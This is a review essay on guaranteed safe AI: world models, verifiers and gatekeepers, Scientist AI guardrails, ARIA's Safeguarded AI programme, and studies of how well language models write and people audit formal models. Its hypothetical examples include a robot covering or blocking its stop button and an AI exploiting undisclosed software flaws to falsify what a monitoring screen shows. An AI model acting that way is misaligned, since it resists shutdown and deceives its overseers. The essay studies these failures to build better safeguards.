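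The framework makes no assumptions about how the AI system produces its output. The delivery robot's policy could come from a classical planner, from a neural network that nobody can interpret, or from a supplier the owner doesn't trust. If the specification requires the chance of an injury during a shift to be below 1 in 100,000, the verifier applies the same test to all three. The guarantee can be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate that approaches such a limit with more computation.

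This means that people need to understand the world model rather than the AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the model may be much easier to understand. The rules of chess, for example, are simpler than a policy that plays chess well. They accept that whether this holds for a given real-world task is an empirical question.

### What the model has to include

Some guarantees need almost no world model. Engineers can prove from a robot's program alone that its computer never sends a "drive" signal after receiving a "stop" signal, because this concerns only the program's inputs and outputs. To prove that the robot never injures anyone, which is a claim about outcomes, they also need a description of the motors, the floor and the people nearby.

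Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the world model to cover every future effect of the system and its surroundings that is relevant to the specification. Where feasible, the model should also allow for more possibilities than can really occur. A system whose model omits something relevant to safety doesn't meet their definition of guaranteed safe AI, however good the proof is.

Writing the specification exposes some omissions in the world model. The delivery robot's original model contains no people, so engineers would have to add them before they could write "never injures anyone" in its terms. But nothing would prompt them to add the electric cable that the technician is repairing, because the specification makes sense without it.

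A narrower specification needs a smaller world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, which might need only a description of the machine and a list of forbidden sequences. They also describe a more ambitious system that would verify, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. It could protect against pathogens that aren't on any list, but its world model would have to describe how molecular structure leads to disease.

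A safety specification also differs from a typical reward function because it must be possible to satisfy it completely. The robot can always gain from one more parcel, but once a policy meets the specification, there is no reason to search for one that meets it better. This reduces the pressure that leads planners to exploit their models, but doesn't remove it, because somebody still has to search for a policy that passes. If one proposed policy in 10,000 is safe, and errors in the model allow one unsafe policy in 1,000 to pass, about ten unsafe policies will pass for every safe one.

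### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if people succeeded in building it.

| Level | World model | Example for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions are implicit in the training data and the system's design. | A policy that imitates recordings of human couriers |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read | A neural network that predicts the next camera image |
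| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to models that experts wrote | A system that proposes many accounts of how staff move around, including the building manager's |
| 3 | One or more causal models that experts have fully audited | A machine-written program of the office that engineers have read line by line |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physics | A braking model derived from the physics of wheels and floors |
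| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world. | A proof that the computer never sends "drive" after "stop" |

A model is a *sound abstraction* if everything the physical system can do corresponds to something the model allows. The model can leave out detail and can allow things that never happen. The earlier model, in which people move at up to 2 metres per second, is sound only if nobody can move faster than that. If a model is sound, a proof that no collision can occur in it also applies to the real system.

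Dalrymple and colleagues place hand-written models at Level 4 or 5. This seems too generous as a general rule. People wrote Uber's rules for predicting paths, and investigators could read them, but the rules didn't allow for what the woman in Tempe was doing. Since the ranking assumes success, a model's level isn't evidence that the model is right.

One system can combine world models of different levels, such as a strong model of its sensors and a weaker model of its interactions with people. A guarantee about injuries would depend on both, so verifying a robot's brakes against the laws of physics couldn't make up for a bad model of the people around it.

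### Training the policy inside the model

David Dalrymple (davidad), one of the framework's two lead authors, had earlier proposed a design that relies even more on the world model. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, the system would learn its policy inside the model as well as pass a check there. The aim was a system powerful enough to end the period in which AI could cause a global catastrophe, without causing one itself.

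Kolly and Segerie describe the steps in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*. Language models translate scientific knowledge into a formal world model, which people check line by line. Other language models help people specify what must not happen in the world model's terms. Reinforcement learning trains a policy in the world model, and a model checker tries to prove limits on what the policy will do. People then examine the policy with other safety methods before using it.

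The world model is a set of models, as in infra-Bayesianism, and the proof must hold for the worst of them. The hope is that every harmful plan will be exposed by at least one model. For example, a policy that parks a trolley in front of the stop button fails if even one model includes the fact that trolleys block people's way. Adding models catches more harmful plans but may also rule out useful ones.

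Training inside the model might prevent some harmful plans from arising. According to davidad, the formal model is the only source of information for the central training process, so a policy trained in a world without trolleys can't learn to block the button with one. But in the version Kolly and Segerie describe, the policy's initial ideas come from pretrained language models, whose training text covers trolleys, locked doors and bribes. Further training in a world without these things gives the policy no reward for using them, but it may not erase what the policy already contains.

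The plan depends on four hypotheses:

- **Scientific sufficiency:** People can build a world model that describes enough of the critical processes accurately enough for the purpose, and a group of people can understand all of it as well as scientists understand existing science.
- **Deontic sufficiency:** People can find a set of understandable conditions that, if met, make it very likely that humanity survives, and a system can meet them with existing or foreseeable technology.
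- **Model-checking feasibility:** Computers can prove useful limits on a trained policy's behaviour soon enough for developers to adopt the method.
- **Time-bounded optimisation:** Training can produce capable agents that work within a fixed period and don't lock in outcomes beyond it.

The second hypothesis doesn't require a full account of human values. Kolly and Segerie give the example of hearing, which people can protect by keeping sound below 80 decibels, without understanding music. Many of the proposed conditions would forbid the system from crossing boundaries, such as a person's body. They would cover violence and pandemics but not cancer, which develops inside the body. Even with a perfect world model, the system would therefore prevent only some kinds of harm.

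The time limit also solves only part of the problem. Designers could make the reward negative after a deadline, which would give the agent a reason to shut down. If the delivery robot lost a point for every step it ran after the tenth, it would stop on time. During the first ten steps, though, it would still deliver more parcels by covering its stop button.

The scientific sufficiency hypothesis requires the most from the world model. The model would have to span many scales, from quantum chemistry to human society, although it could use the finest scale only where necessary. For example, it would have to include reactions that could cause an explosion if a robot is carrying out a chemistry experiment, but not if the robot is delivering parcels. The model could leave out unsolved questions in physics if the checker rejected any plan that might depend on them.

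Dalrymple expected this model to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. A reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's account found that very implausible and doubted that anyone could use the approach to run a provably safe robot factory. In a later review, one of the two authors said their main concern about the plan was its complete lack of prototypes.

In the original proposal, davidad argues that the plan will fail harmlessly if any hypothesis is false, because people will notice before they deploy the system. This is convincing for model checking, because a missing proof is easy to notice, but less convincing for scientific sufficiency, because a model that leaves out an important hazard can still yield a valid proof. The omission will probably make the proof simpler.

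As a partial safeguard, the proposal would have AI services search for events that the model allows but that would surprise people. This is a good way to find things the model wrongly allows, but the search could not generate an event that the model has no way to represent.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who also co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI framework, proposed Scientist AI in 2025. It would learn its world model from data and use it to make predictions, with no goals of its own. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to build it. LawZero's *Research* describes its two main parts as a generator that proposes ideas and a neutral estimator that judges them.

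Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose training the predictor on data that would separate facts from claims. If a caretaker writes that a corridor is clear, the data record that the caretaker wrote this. Whether the corridor is clear is a separate statement, and the predictor has to estimate its probability. This is meant to let the predictor explain what people write, including the goals they express, without imitating it. They set out the requirements for converting training data into this form but do not give a finished algorithm.

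Training also never rewards the predictor for the effects of its predictions. This matters because some forecasts affect the outcomes they predict. Suppose a canteen has a 10% chance of running out of soup if the published forecast is 10%, but a 90% chance if it is 90%, because people then arrive early. Either forecast would be accurate. A system rewarded for what happens after it answers might learn to give one of them more often. In Scientist AI, separate code would choose between them by explicit rules that people can audit.

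Holtman's question-answering system avoids the same problem by planning as if nobody will see its answer. The Scientist AI predictor can forecast how people will react to its answers, but its training is meant to give it no reason to prefer one reaction over another.

The predictor could also serve as a guardrail for other AI systems. For each proposed action, it would estimate the probability of a specific harm with and without the action. It would block the action if the logarithm of the odds of harm rose by more than a set limit. With a limit of 1, it would block an action that raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1%, which increases the log-odds by 2.3. It would allow one that raises the chance from 50% to 60%, which increases the log-odds by only 0.4, even though this adds 10 percentage points of risk rather than 0.9. Designers would therefore need to choose the limit carefully for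 situations that are already dangerous.

The main result from 2026 is an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would allow serious harm despite the guardrail:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group randomly initialised predictors by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, training can raise the share to at most one in a million.

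The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. If a predictor had to underestimate the danger in 20 separate questions, each with an independent 1 in 10 chance of error, the chance of all 20 errors would be 10⁻²⁰. But if one misunderstanding could cause all 20 errors, the chance might be close to 1 in 10. Bengio and colleagues argue that C is small because training never favours dangerous predictors directly, though they accept that it might favour them by accident. The usefulness of the limit depends on R and C, which researchers have yet to measure in a real system.

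The result also leaves open whether the world model is right, because it compares the predictor with the ideal Bayesian posterior rather than with the truth. If the data contain nothing about live cables, the posterior may give a low probability of harm, and an honest predictor will then approve a dangerous action. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems don't settle whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards.

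Scientist AI is also harder to audit than a hand-written model. Its predictor can show the statements it used to reach an answer, but beliefs it can't express as statements may stay hidden. Dalrymple and colleagues placed an earlier version of Bengio's approach at Level 2, or Level 4 if the resulting model passes further checks.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case that depends on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and says the team has proposed experiments to test those assumptions. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail.

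### Does a formal model only move the problem?

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, points to gaps between the specification that a proof covers, the program and the real world. Somebody still has to close the gap between model and reality, so Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent their time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't happen.

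Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world that may be false, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They argue that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure a system is safe, presumably no other method can ensure it either.

This is a good answer to anyone who demands certainty, but different methods rely on different assumptions. A month-long trial of the delivery robot relies on the assumption that the next month will be similar. Nobody needs to have thought of technicians beforehand, because the robot will probably meet one during the trial. A formal model can cover rare events that a trial would miss, but only if somebody has included them. The two methods therefore complement each other, and a failure in the trial can show engineers what to add to the model.

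Hatfield-Dodds also thinks neural networks have far too many weights to reason about. Even a small language model has billions, and a proof that treats them as exact real numbers may not apply to the rounded numbers a computer uses. This is a serious problem for verifying a whole network, but it matters less if the verifier checks each plan separately, since it can then ignore the weights that produced the plan.

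Andrew Dickson objects that physics, chemistry and biology don't have the complete rules that a formal model would need. Even with those rules, engineers would have to measure the starting state of the world in enormous detail. Dickson points out that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. He also notes that engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but proved only that the software was free of certain internal faults, not that the rover would land safely.

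Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the framework, answers that physicists have a complete account of the fundamental laws that govern everyday conditions. Engineers in each field also have formal models and design rules that they have tested by experiment. Most importantly, engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, so they don't have to verify every possible system.

Knowing the fundamental laws is a weaker reply than it seems, because nobody can calculate the behaviour of an office from particle physics. Engineers often connect the two with measurements, which apply only to the conditions measured. Designing systems so that they are easier to verify is a better reply. For example, a robot that can't exceed walking pace needs a much simpler safety argument than a faster one. Engineers can enforce that limit in the motor, but they can't design the behaviour of the people around the robot.

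Dickson's demand for detail applies more to exact predictions than to guarantees. For example, a model that allows a person to be anywhere within 2 metres after one second needs only a rough starting position. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee, as in their (1 − ε)ⁿ bound. Including uncertainty doesn't help with a hazard that nobody has represented.

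Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that accurate models are feasible because many of the worst scenarios involve an AI system reliably carrying out complicated plans, which requires a sufficiently predictable world. So if AI can become that dangerous, people should be able to build adequate models. The inference has two weaknesses. A dangerous system needs to predict the results of only one successful plan, and can correct its course along the way, whereas a safety model has to cover every plan the system might propose. The system's own model also doesn't have to be legible.

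### Unknown software flaws

A commenter on the Open Agency Architecture asked how the world model would account for undisclosed software flaws. Suppose people want a guarantee that a screen will always show which programs are running on a computer. An AI system might exploit an undisclosed flaw to change what the screen shows. The commenter wondered whether the world model would have to include every such flaw, or whether people would first have to verify all the computer's hardware and software, which might cost more than the Large Hadron Collider.

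Another commenter suggested a conservative model, which rejects any action unless it can rule out that the action exploits a flaw, so nobody needs to list the flaws. For example, engineers might test a lift's response to ten fixed messages, and the verifier would then let the delivery robot send the lift only those. It would reject any other message, including many harmless ones. Training the AI system against this check would encourage it to find simple actions that are easy to verify.

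The first commenter doubted that a system could do much useful work under such a rule. The doubt is reasonable for an AI system that has to use the internet, where an ordinary request might trigger a fault in a distant server that nobody has modelled. A conservative verifier would have to reject nearly all such requests. It could allow more of them if more of the world's software came with a proof of correctness. Producing such software has since become a main aim of the best-known programme in this field.

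### How Safeguarded AI changed course

Dalrymple set up the Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Ammann recounts in *Safeguarded AI* that the original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", which would check its outputs against a world model and a specification. One part of the programme would build the modelling tools, another would develop machine-learning systems to use them, and the last would apply both to real problems.

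In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the main machine-learning phase shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme moved the phase's £18 million into its tools.

Later progress in mathematics supports that decision. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The proof has 17 million lines, too many for anyone to read. *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude* (Linford, 2026) reports that dozens of people ran it through proof-checking software, and volunteer mathematicians certified it within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated this division of labour. An untrusted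 AI system can search for a proof of any length, because people only need to trust the program that checks it, which can be a few hundred lines long.

This makes verification much easier but doesn't make the world model more accurate. The Riemann hypothesis is about numbers, which mathematicians have defined exactly, but a computer-checked proof that the delivery robot never hits anyone would still depend on the assumed limit on how fast people move.

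A revised plan from May 2026 by the programme's new director, Nora Ammann, reflects this shift. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, people will mainly need to trust the specifications and assumptions behind them. The programme is therefore also funding tools that help people write and audit these, for instance by showing them unusual cases and hidden assumptions.

The revised plan also calls for more than one modelling language, because different parts of a system's world suit different kinds of mathematics. For the delivery robot, differential equations can describe braking, a Markov process can describe presses of the stop button, and a set of possibilities without probabilities can describe people's movements. If ARIA required one language for everything, people couldn't model any system that didn't fit it, just as EMPA's game language couldn't express action at a distance.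 The programme aims for a common foundation on which people can combine such languages. However, Kolly and Segerie warned that experts could struggle to check a world model written in such an abstract framework.

Some of the new tools would make proofs about neural networks more practical by using certificates, which are hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a network steers the delivery robot, and x is the robot's distance from the middle of the corridor. If x² falls by at least 19% at every step, x falls by at least 10%, so a robot that starts within half a metre of the middle stays within that distance. An AI system can search for a suitable quantity like x², and a simple program can check that it always falls. The check still relies on a model of how the robot responds to steering, and that model may be wrong on a wet floor.

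The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity. An earlier American project, HACMS, showed that formally verified software could withstand determined attacks on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. ARIA's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall to protect connections between parts of the power grid, water systems and air traffic control. Software suits this approach better than a busy corridor because engineers can describe a program's rules exactly, although attackers can still exploit the hardware or the software's users.

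Ammann also judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now puts more emphasis on making society resilient to AI, which changes the purpose of its world models. A gatekeeper uses a model to restrict what an AI system may do. A verified firewall instead protects a water system from attack by any AI, including one whose developers never agreed to restrict it, but the AI can still plan an attack on something else.

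Energy networks, transport and medical devices may follow if the tools work well enough. The programme also aims to support models of the climate, epidemics and the economy, where the causes are often uncertain. For these, Ammann suggests that verifiers may have to check that a model is consistent rather than correct. A consistent model of an epidemic can still be wrong about how the disease spreads.

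## Does the model stay readable and correct when AI writes it?

In several recent proposals, AI writes the world model and people audit it. ARIA is funding tools to help the auditors. How much help they will need depends on how often the generated models are wrong and how well people can spot the errors.

### Most generated models run, but few match

Djaffal and colleagues tested how well language models turn a plain-English description into a formal world model. They wrote 44 scenarios: nine simple games, 11 open-ended situations, 14 cases involving local customs, and ten toy problems for testing their scoring method. Five language models generated 410 world models, either as structured lists or as Python programs. Each world model had to define the players, what each player can do and observe, and how likely each result is.

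The first check was mechanical and tested, for instance, whether the probabilities of an action's results added up to 1. Of the 135 game models, 134 passed. The researchers then compared those 134 with reference models they had written themselves. Only 28 matched exactly, and the mean agreement was 0.366 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This score combines two fractions. Coverage is the share of the reference model's structure that the generated model reproduces. Precision is the share of the generated model's structure that also appears in the reference. The score is

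2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision).

Suppose the reference model of the delivery robot's stop button has four transitions. A generated model with those four and six others has a coverage of 1, a precision of 0.4 and a score of 0.57. A generated model with two of the four and no others has a coverage of 0.5, a precision of 1 and a score of 0.67. The second model scores higher even if the transitions it leaves out are the ones in which somebody presses the button. A low score therefore means that a model differs from the reference, but not that the difference is dangerous.

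| Language model | Coverage | Precision | Mean score | Exact matches (of 27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 9 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 1 |

In the games, precision was lower than coverage for every language model, so Djaffal and colleagues conclude that the main error was adding structure. In one bidding game, the reference had two possible bids and the case ruled out inventing others, but Claude Opus 5 wrote a model with four bids and 101 states. A planner using that model could choose a bid that doesn't exist.

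In the open-ended situations, four of the five language models made the opposite error and left out a lot. Their precision was 0.77 or more, so most of what they wrote belonged in the model, but their coverage was 0.38 or less. This error is more worrying for safety, because omissions are hard to notice and people most need help with open-ended situations. Claude Opus 5, which added the most to the games, had by far the highest coverage here, at 0.72. Adding too much may be the better error when the aim is to leave nobody out.

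The results also varied between attempts. The researchers gave each language model the same request three times for each game. All three generated models matched the reference in only 4 of the 45 combinations of language model and game. An auditor who approves one generated model therefore can't assume that the next one will be the same.

The study has several limits. The comparison of games stops three steps after the start, so it misses any later difference. It also marks down valid models that describe the same situation in more or less detail, which is why one hand-written toy model scored only 0.68. The language models wrote the games with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so they might do better in normal use. No human annotators have yet judged whether the models of open-ended situations are faithful. The researchers also didn't run a planner on any of the models, so they don't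 know how often the errors would lead to a bad decision.

A better language model may not write much more faithful specifications. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested three models on writing formal requirements for computer programs. GPT-5.5 made far fewer syntax errors than the other two, but about a third of its syntactically correct specifications were classified as correct. Its overall success rate was only slightly higher than the others'.

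### What naming a country changed

For the 14 scenarios about local customs, Djaffal and colleagues gave each language model one description that named the country and one that didn't. Naming the country hardly affected scores on an automatic checklist of what the world model should include and avoid, with the average changing by at most 0.019. But structural agreement with the reference fell for four of the five language models, by as much as 0.144 for Qwen. Each language model had only one attempt per description, so the smaller changes may be due to chance.

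In one scenario, a robot that supports a personnel department receives an anonymous complaint about a manager, with no evidence. The researchers tried several location labels. When the label mentioned India, Llama wrote a model with eight states, in which the robot could go straight from analysing the evidence to taking action. When the label mentioned Native Americans in the USA, Llama wrote a chain of 16 states.

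None of the models contained a stereotyped word, so an auditor who read only one of them might see nothing wrong. But a verifier that counts the opportunities people have to intervene before the robot acts would get different counts from the two models. Djaffal and colleagues don't call this bias yet, because independent annotators still have to judge whether the scenario justifies the differences. Until then, an auditor could generate the model with and without such a label and look for the cause of any change.

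### Language models that forecast consequences

Some guardrails have no formal model and instead ask a language model what a proposed action will lead to. LawZero's planned guardrail is similar but uses a predictor trained to be honest. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of prediction with ordinary language models in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*.

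Four AI agents did office-style computer work and simulated household tasks under three arrangements. In the first, the agent had no outside forecasts. In the second, it could ask for a forecast but was free to ignore it. In the third, a guard checked proposed actions against a forecast and sent risky ones back for revision.

Optional forecasts had no consistent effect, and some agents became slightly less safe. The compulsory check helped all four agents follow the safety rules in computer work, although some completed less of the work. In household tasks, it clearly increased the share of tasks completed safely for only one of the four. It also made the agents process about six times as much text in computer work and three times as much in household tasks.

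The results were mixed partly because the forecasts often missed risks, particularly those several actions ahead. High overall accuracy can hide these misses. If 5 of 100 actions are dangerous, a predictor that labels every action safe is right 95% of the time but misses every dangerous one.

The agents also didn't always use the forecasts properly. Some of the safety gains remained when the researchers replaced the forecasts with irrelevant or wrong ones, which suggests part of the benefit came from obstructing the agent. When the researchers tested each action in a separate copy of the environment, so its immediate result was known, agents still broke safety rules later in the task. A guardrail therefore has to check where a whole plan leads, not only the next action, as a verifier with a formal model is meant to do.

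### Models in no human language

A world model that an AI system learns for itself may not be in words or code. In 2026, a commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a post about superintelligent AI, suggested a way to use such a model. Developers would separate the world model from the policy and run the policy many times inside the model. If the simulated futures contained mass deaths, or strange distant effects unrelated to the goal, they would discard the policy.

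Byrnes, who had raised similar doubts about Holtman's method, replied with an example. In it, the world model has ten million unlabelled nodes and a billion connections, each recording how strongly one numbered node implies another. One connection might mean that a certain brand of tyre often goes with a certain style of hubcap, but nobody knows that. A plan is a list of a few thousand of these nodes. Byrnes asked what procedure would reveal whether such a plan kills people.

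He also pointed out that the model would keep changing. A person consults and edits their own world model perhaps five times a second, and an AI system working at human speed would presumably do the same, making 144,000 edits in an eight-hour day. At one minute per edit, an inspector would need 300 working days to check them. Software could check them faster, but somebody would first have to work out how it should recognise a dangerous edit.

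The reader's proposal requires labels only for the nodes that represent outcomes people care about. Engineers might find some of these nodes by showing the system recordings of known events and seeing which nodes respond. But those labels could become wrong as the model changes.

Simulated trials are more promising for narrow systems. The reader's example was a model of a car and its surroundings that predicts reliably for 30 seconds. Collisions are fairly easy to define, and engineers could freeze the model between inspections. Byrnes was more concerned with systems that could start companies or seize political power. Those systems would have to keep learning without people checking each step.

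An earlier post, *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, gives a reason to hope that people won't have to decode such a model one node at a time. Several parts of an AI system, such as its planner and its learned habits, need to use the same world model, so the model should store its concepts in a consistent format. People who worked out that format could then read the whole model.

The same post describes evidence against this. After researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it described the tower as being in Rome but didn't mention it when asked about Rome. The model's facts about Rome were apparently not all in one place. The post predicts that more capable systems will be better organised, but people can't rely on that until somebody has found such a format.

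### Compressing knowledge into readable code

In *Research Agenda*, Thane Ruthenis proposes a way to avoid unlabelled models. A program would compress a large body of data into the shortest possible description, which would serve as the world model. People could consult it directly for scientific knowledge, without an agent.

The argument is that short descriptions tend to be well organised. Suppose a building has 200 fire doors. A model that repeats the same 30-word rule for each door takes 6,000 words, while one that defines "fire door" once in 30 words and then adds one word per door takes 230. Shortening the model this way requires a concept that people also use.

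Ruthenis would measure description length in a language people can read, such as Python. This discourages storing knowledge in a neural network, because the description would have to list every weight separately. The program could still introduce unfamiliar concepts, but the shortest way to define them should be to build them from simpler ones in small steps. A reader could then trace any concept back to something familiar. The compression process may use neural networks, as long as its result is readable.

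Ruthenis divides the work into three problems:

- **Learning abstractions:** The program has to find the concept that a group of details has in common, such as the cell that a set of molecules forms. In September 2025, Ruthenis considered the theory of this well developed.
- **Recognising them elsewhere:** The same concept can appear in different data, as when a newspaper's front page covers different events each day. Ruthenis had an idea of how to do this but no formal account.
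- **Assembling the data:** The program has to sort raw data into comparable examples before it knows which concepts it is looking for. Ruthenis had only preliminary ideas about this.

One commenter thought the plan needed a revolution in program induction, the automatic discovery of programs that explain data. Researchers have worked on that problem for decades, including with neural networks. Ruthenis hopes a different body of theory will make the problem easier, but the post doesn't yet give a method others could test.

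Another commenter argued that a good world model needs an agent with goals to decide what is worth knowing, because there is no end to what somebody could learn about, for example, wrinkles in shirts. Ruthenis answers that people can decide by choosing the training data. This seems workable for a model of one subject, such as cell biology, but harder for a model that has to cover everything that might be relevant to an AI system's plans.

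A third commenter cited a theorem by Shane Legg, which implies that powerful predictors must be complex. Ruthenis replied that Wikipedia is also too complex for anyone to hold in mind, but people can use it by looking up only the part they need.

This is a good reply for someone who wants to consult a model, but less so for an auditor. It is easy to find Wikipedia's article on fire doors, but making sure that no article contains a false statement about them would mean searching every article. A safety argument often requires that kind of exhaustive check, because one wrong rule in an obscure part of the model can make a dangerous plan look safe. Good organisation helps if it lets the auditor show that most of the model has no bearing on the plan.

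### Why readable symbols are not enough

Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that a world model used for safety has to be symbolic AI or conventional software. Engineers trust a device because they have a theory of how it works that is simple enough to reason with. Once tests support that theory, engineers can apply it to cases nobody has tested. According to Worden, no such theory exists for a neural network with billions of weights, so its test results can't be extended to untested cases.

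Worden illustrates this with a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up the answers in a huge table of unknown origin. It passes 120 tests, but the next answer could still be wrong. If the program used a known method of multiplication instead, engineers could prove that it works for every pair of numbers.

The argument is too strong in two ways. If the 120 tests are a random sample of the cases the program will face, passing all of them shows with 95% confidence that the program is wrong less than about 2.5% of the time. That is useful evidence, though not enough for a safety guarantee. Engineers can also prove some general properties of neural networks, such as that a network will keep the delivery robot near the middle of the corridor.

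The multiplication table also shows that writing a model in symbols isn't enough to make it auditable. Each entry is easy to read and check, but nobody could audit the whole table by reading it. A machine-written world model with thousands of special cases might be just as hard to audit. People can audit a model when a few general rules account for most of its predictions.

Such rules are hardest to find for people's behaviour. Worden thinks a safety model has to cover it because AI can do as much harm in the social world as in the physical one. Physicists know fairly precisely where a theory such as Newton's applies, but theories in history, psychology and economics have vaguer limits and often don't claim to predict what anyone will do. Worden calls modelling the social world a daunting research challenge.

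### How much can a person audit?

*SysMoBench* (2025) provides the most direct evidence on whether AI-written models are readable. Two experts compared AI-written models of nine real computer systems with human-written ones. The AI-written models were generally readable, with clear structure and sensible names for variables and actions, but some left out variables or actions, and others added unnecessary detail.

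*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people can tell if a set of formal rules is safe. The 62 participants saw the starting position of a simple game of capture the flag and a set of rules for the blue team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win, at least one would lose, or no plan could follow the rules.

The participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the rule sets were valid, so somebody who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. They did well on the valid rule sets but were wrong more often than right when the rules allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that many participants may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. An auditor who did this would approve the delivery robot's rules after imagining one safe trip.

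Translating the formulas into English didn't significantly improve the results, even though participants preferred the English. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The rule sets were short, with 17 to 49 symbols each, whereas a world model for a real robot would be far longer. On the other hand, most participants were new to the notation, and none had the time or tools of a professional auditor.

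Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed people could interpret such formulas. None had tested the claim on anyone but the paper's own authors. Training helps but doesn't remove the problem. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a multi-year study, found common misunderstandings of a similar logic among students of formal methods and experienced researchers.

Mathematicians face a similar task when they translate a theorem into a language that proof-checking software can read. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated and reviewed 50 statements. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the translations (22%). If each part of a world model had the same chance of containing an error after human review, and the errors were independent, a ten-part model would be error-free only about 8% of the time. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026),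 most human reviewers accepted at least three translations that software later showed to be unfaithful.

AI can therefore help with auditing as well as writing, and the researchers corrected all 11 translations before publishing them. Simpler automatic checks find much less. *ProofPatch* (2026) describes tests that look for counterexamples, contradictory assumptions and assumptions that make no difference. These tests are usually right when they flag a statement, but they catch only 5% to 8% of unfaithful statements. Most of the others are true and consistent but about the wrong thing. For example, "some exit is open at every moment" could mean that the same exit always stays open or, more weakly, that at least one exit is open at any given time, and software can't determine which the building's owner wanted.

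Different methods also catch different mistakes. In *AuXSpec* (2026), human review and proof attempts both exposed the error in only 3 of 14 faulty program specifications, so using both methods is better than using either alone. In *EconCSLib* (2026), an AI system that hasn't seen the original statement translates the formal version back into ordinary mathematical writing, and the reviewer compares this translation with the original. For the delivery robot, this might reveal that "never drives into a person" had become "never drives into a person who is standing".

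Siu and colleagues suggest showing auditors sample runs next to the rules, or asking them to choose the valid rule set from several. Sample runs could expose a rule that sends the robot too close to people, but they could not expose that people are missing from the model.

Comparing several models might help the auditor find such omissions. If five AI systems each write a model of the office and only one includes a technician on the floor, the auditor would have reason to ask whether the others should too. But all five might leave out the cable the technician is repairing. The auditor would also have to pick out the missing technician from many harmless differences, since even models of the same simple game rarely match.

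## Can a highly capable agent be held to the model?

Even a correct and readable world model limits an agent's plans only if the agent bases its choices on that model. Engineers could write a flawless model of the office and still give the delivery robot a neural network that learned about offices from other data. The robot could then make every decision without using their model, as Rodionov's game-playing agents could.

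*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, any agent that is good at a wide range of long tasks has learned a world model, even if nobody built one in. Brooks, by contrast, thought that robots could behave intelligently without an explicit model.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that never change. The agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. People can give it any goal that is a sequence of simple steps, such as "reach the mailroom, then go to the lift". A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The *depth* of a goal, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

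For every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability, where δ is its failure rate. If δ is 0.2 and a perfect agent would succeed half the time, this agent must succeed at least 40% of the time. Its training and internal design don't matter, except that it must always make the same choice in the same circumstances.

Suppose a fire door opens on 30% of pushes, and a researcher wants to learn this figure from the robot's behaviour alone. The researcher gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can turn left and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or turn right and then have it open more than k times in ten pushes. The first turn shows which alternative the robot is pursuing, so the researcher doesn't need to watch it push the door.

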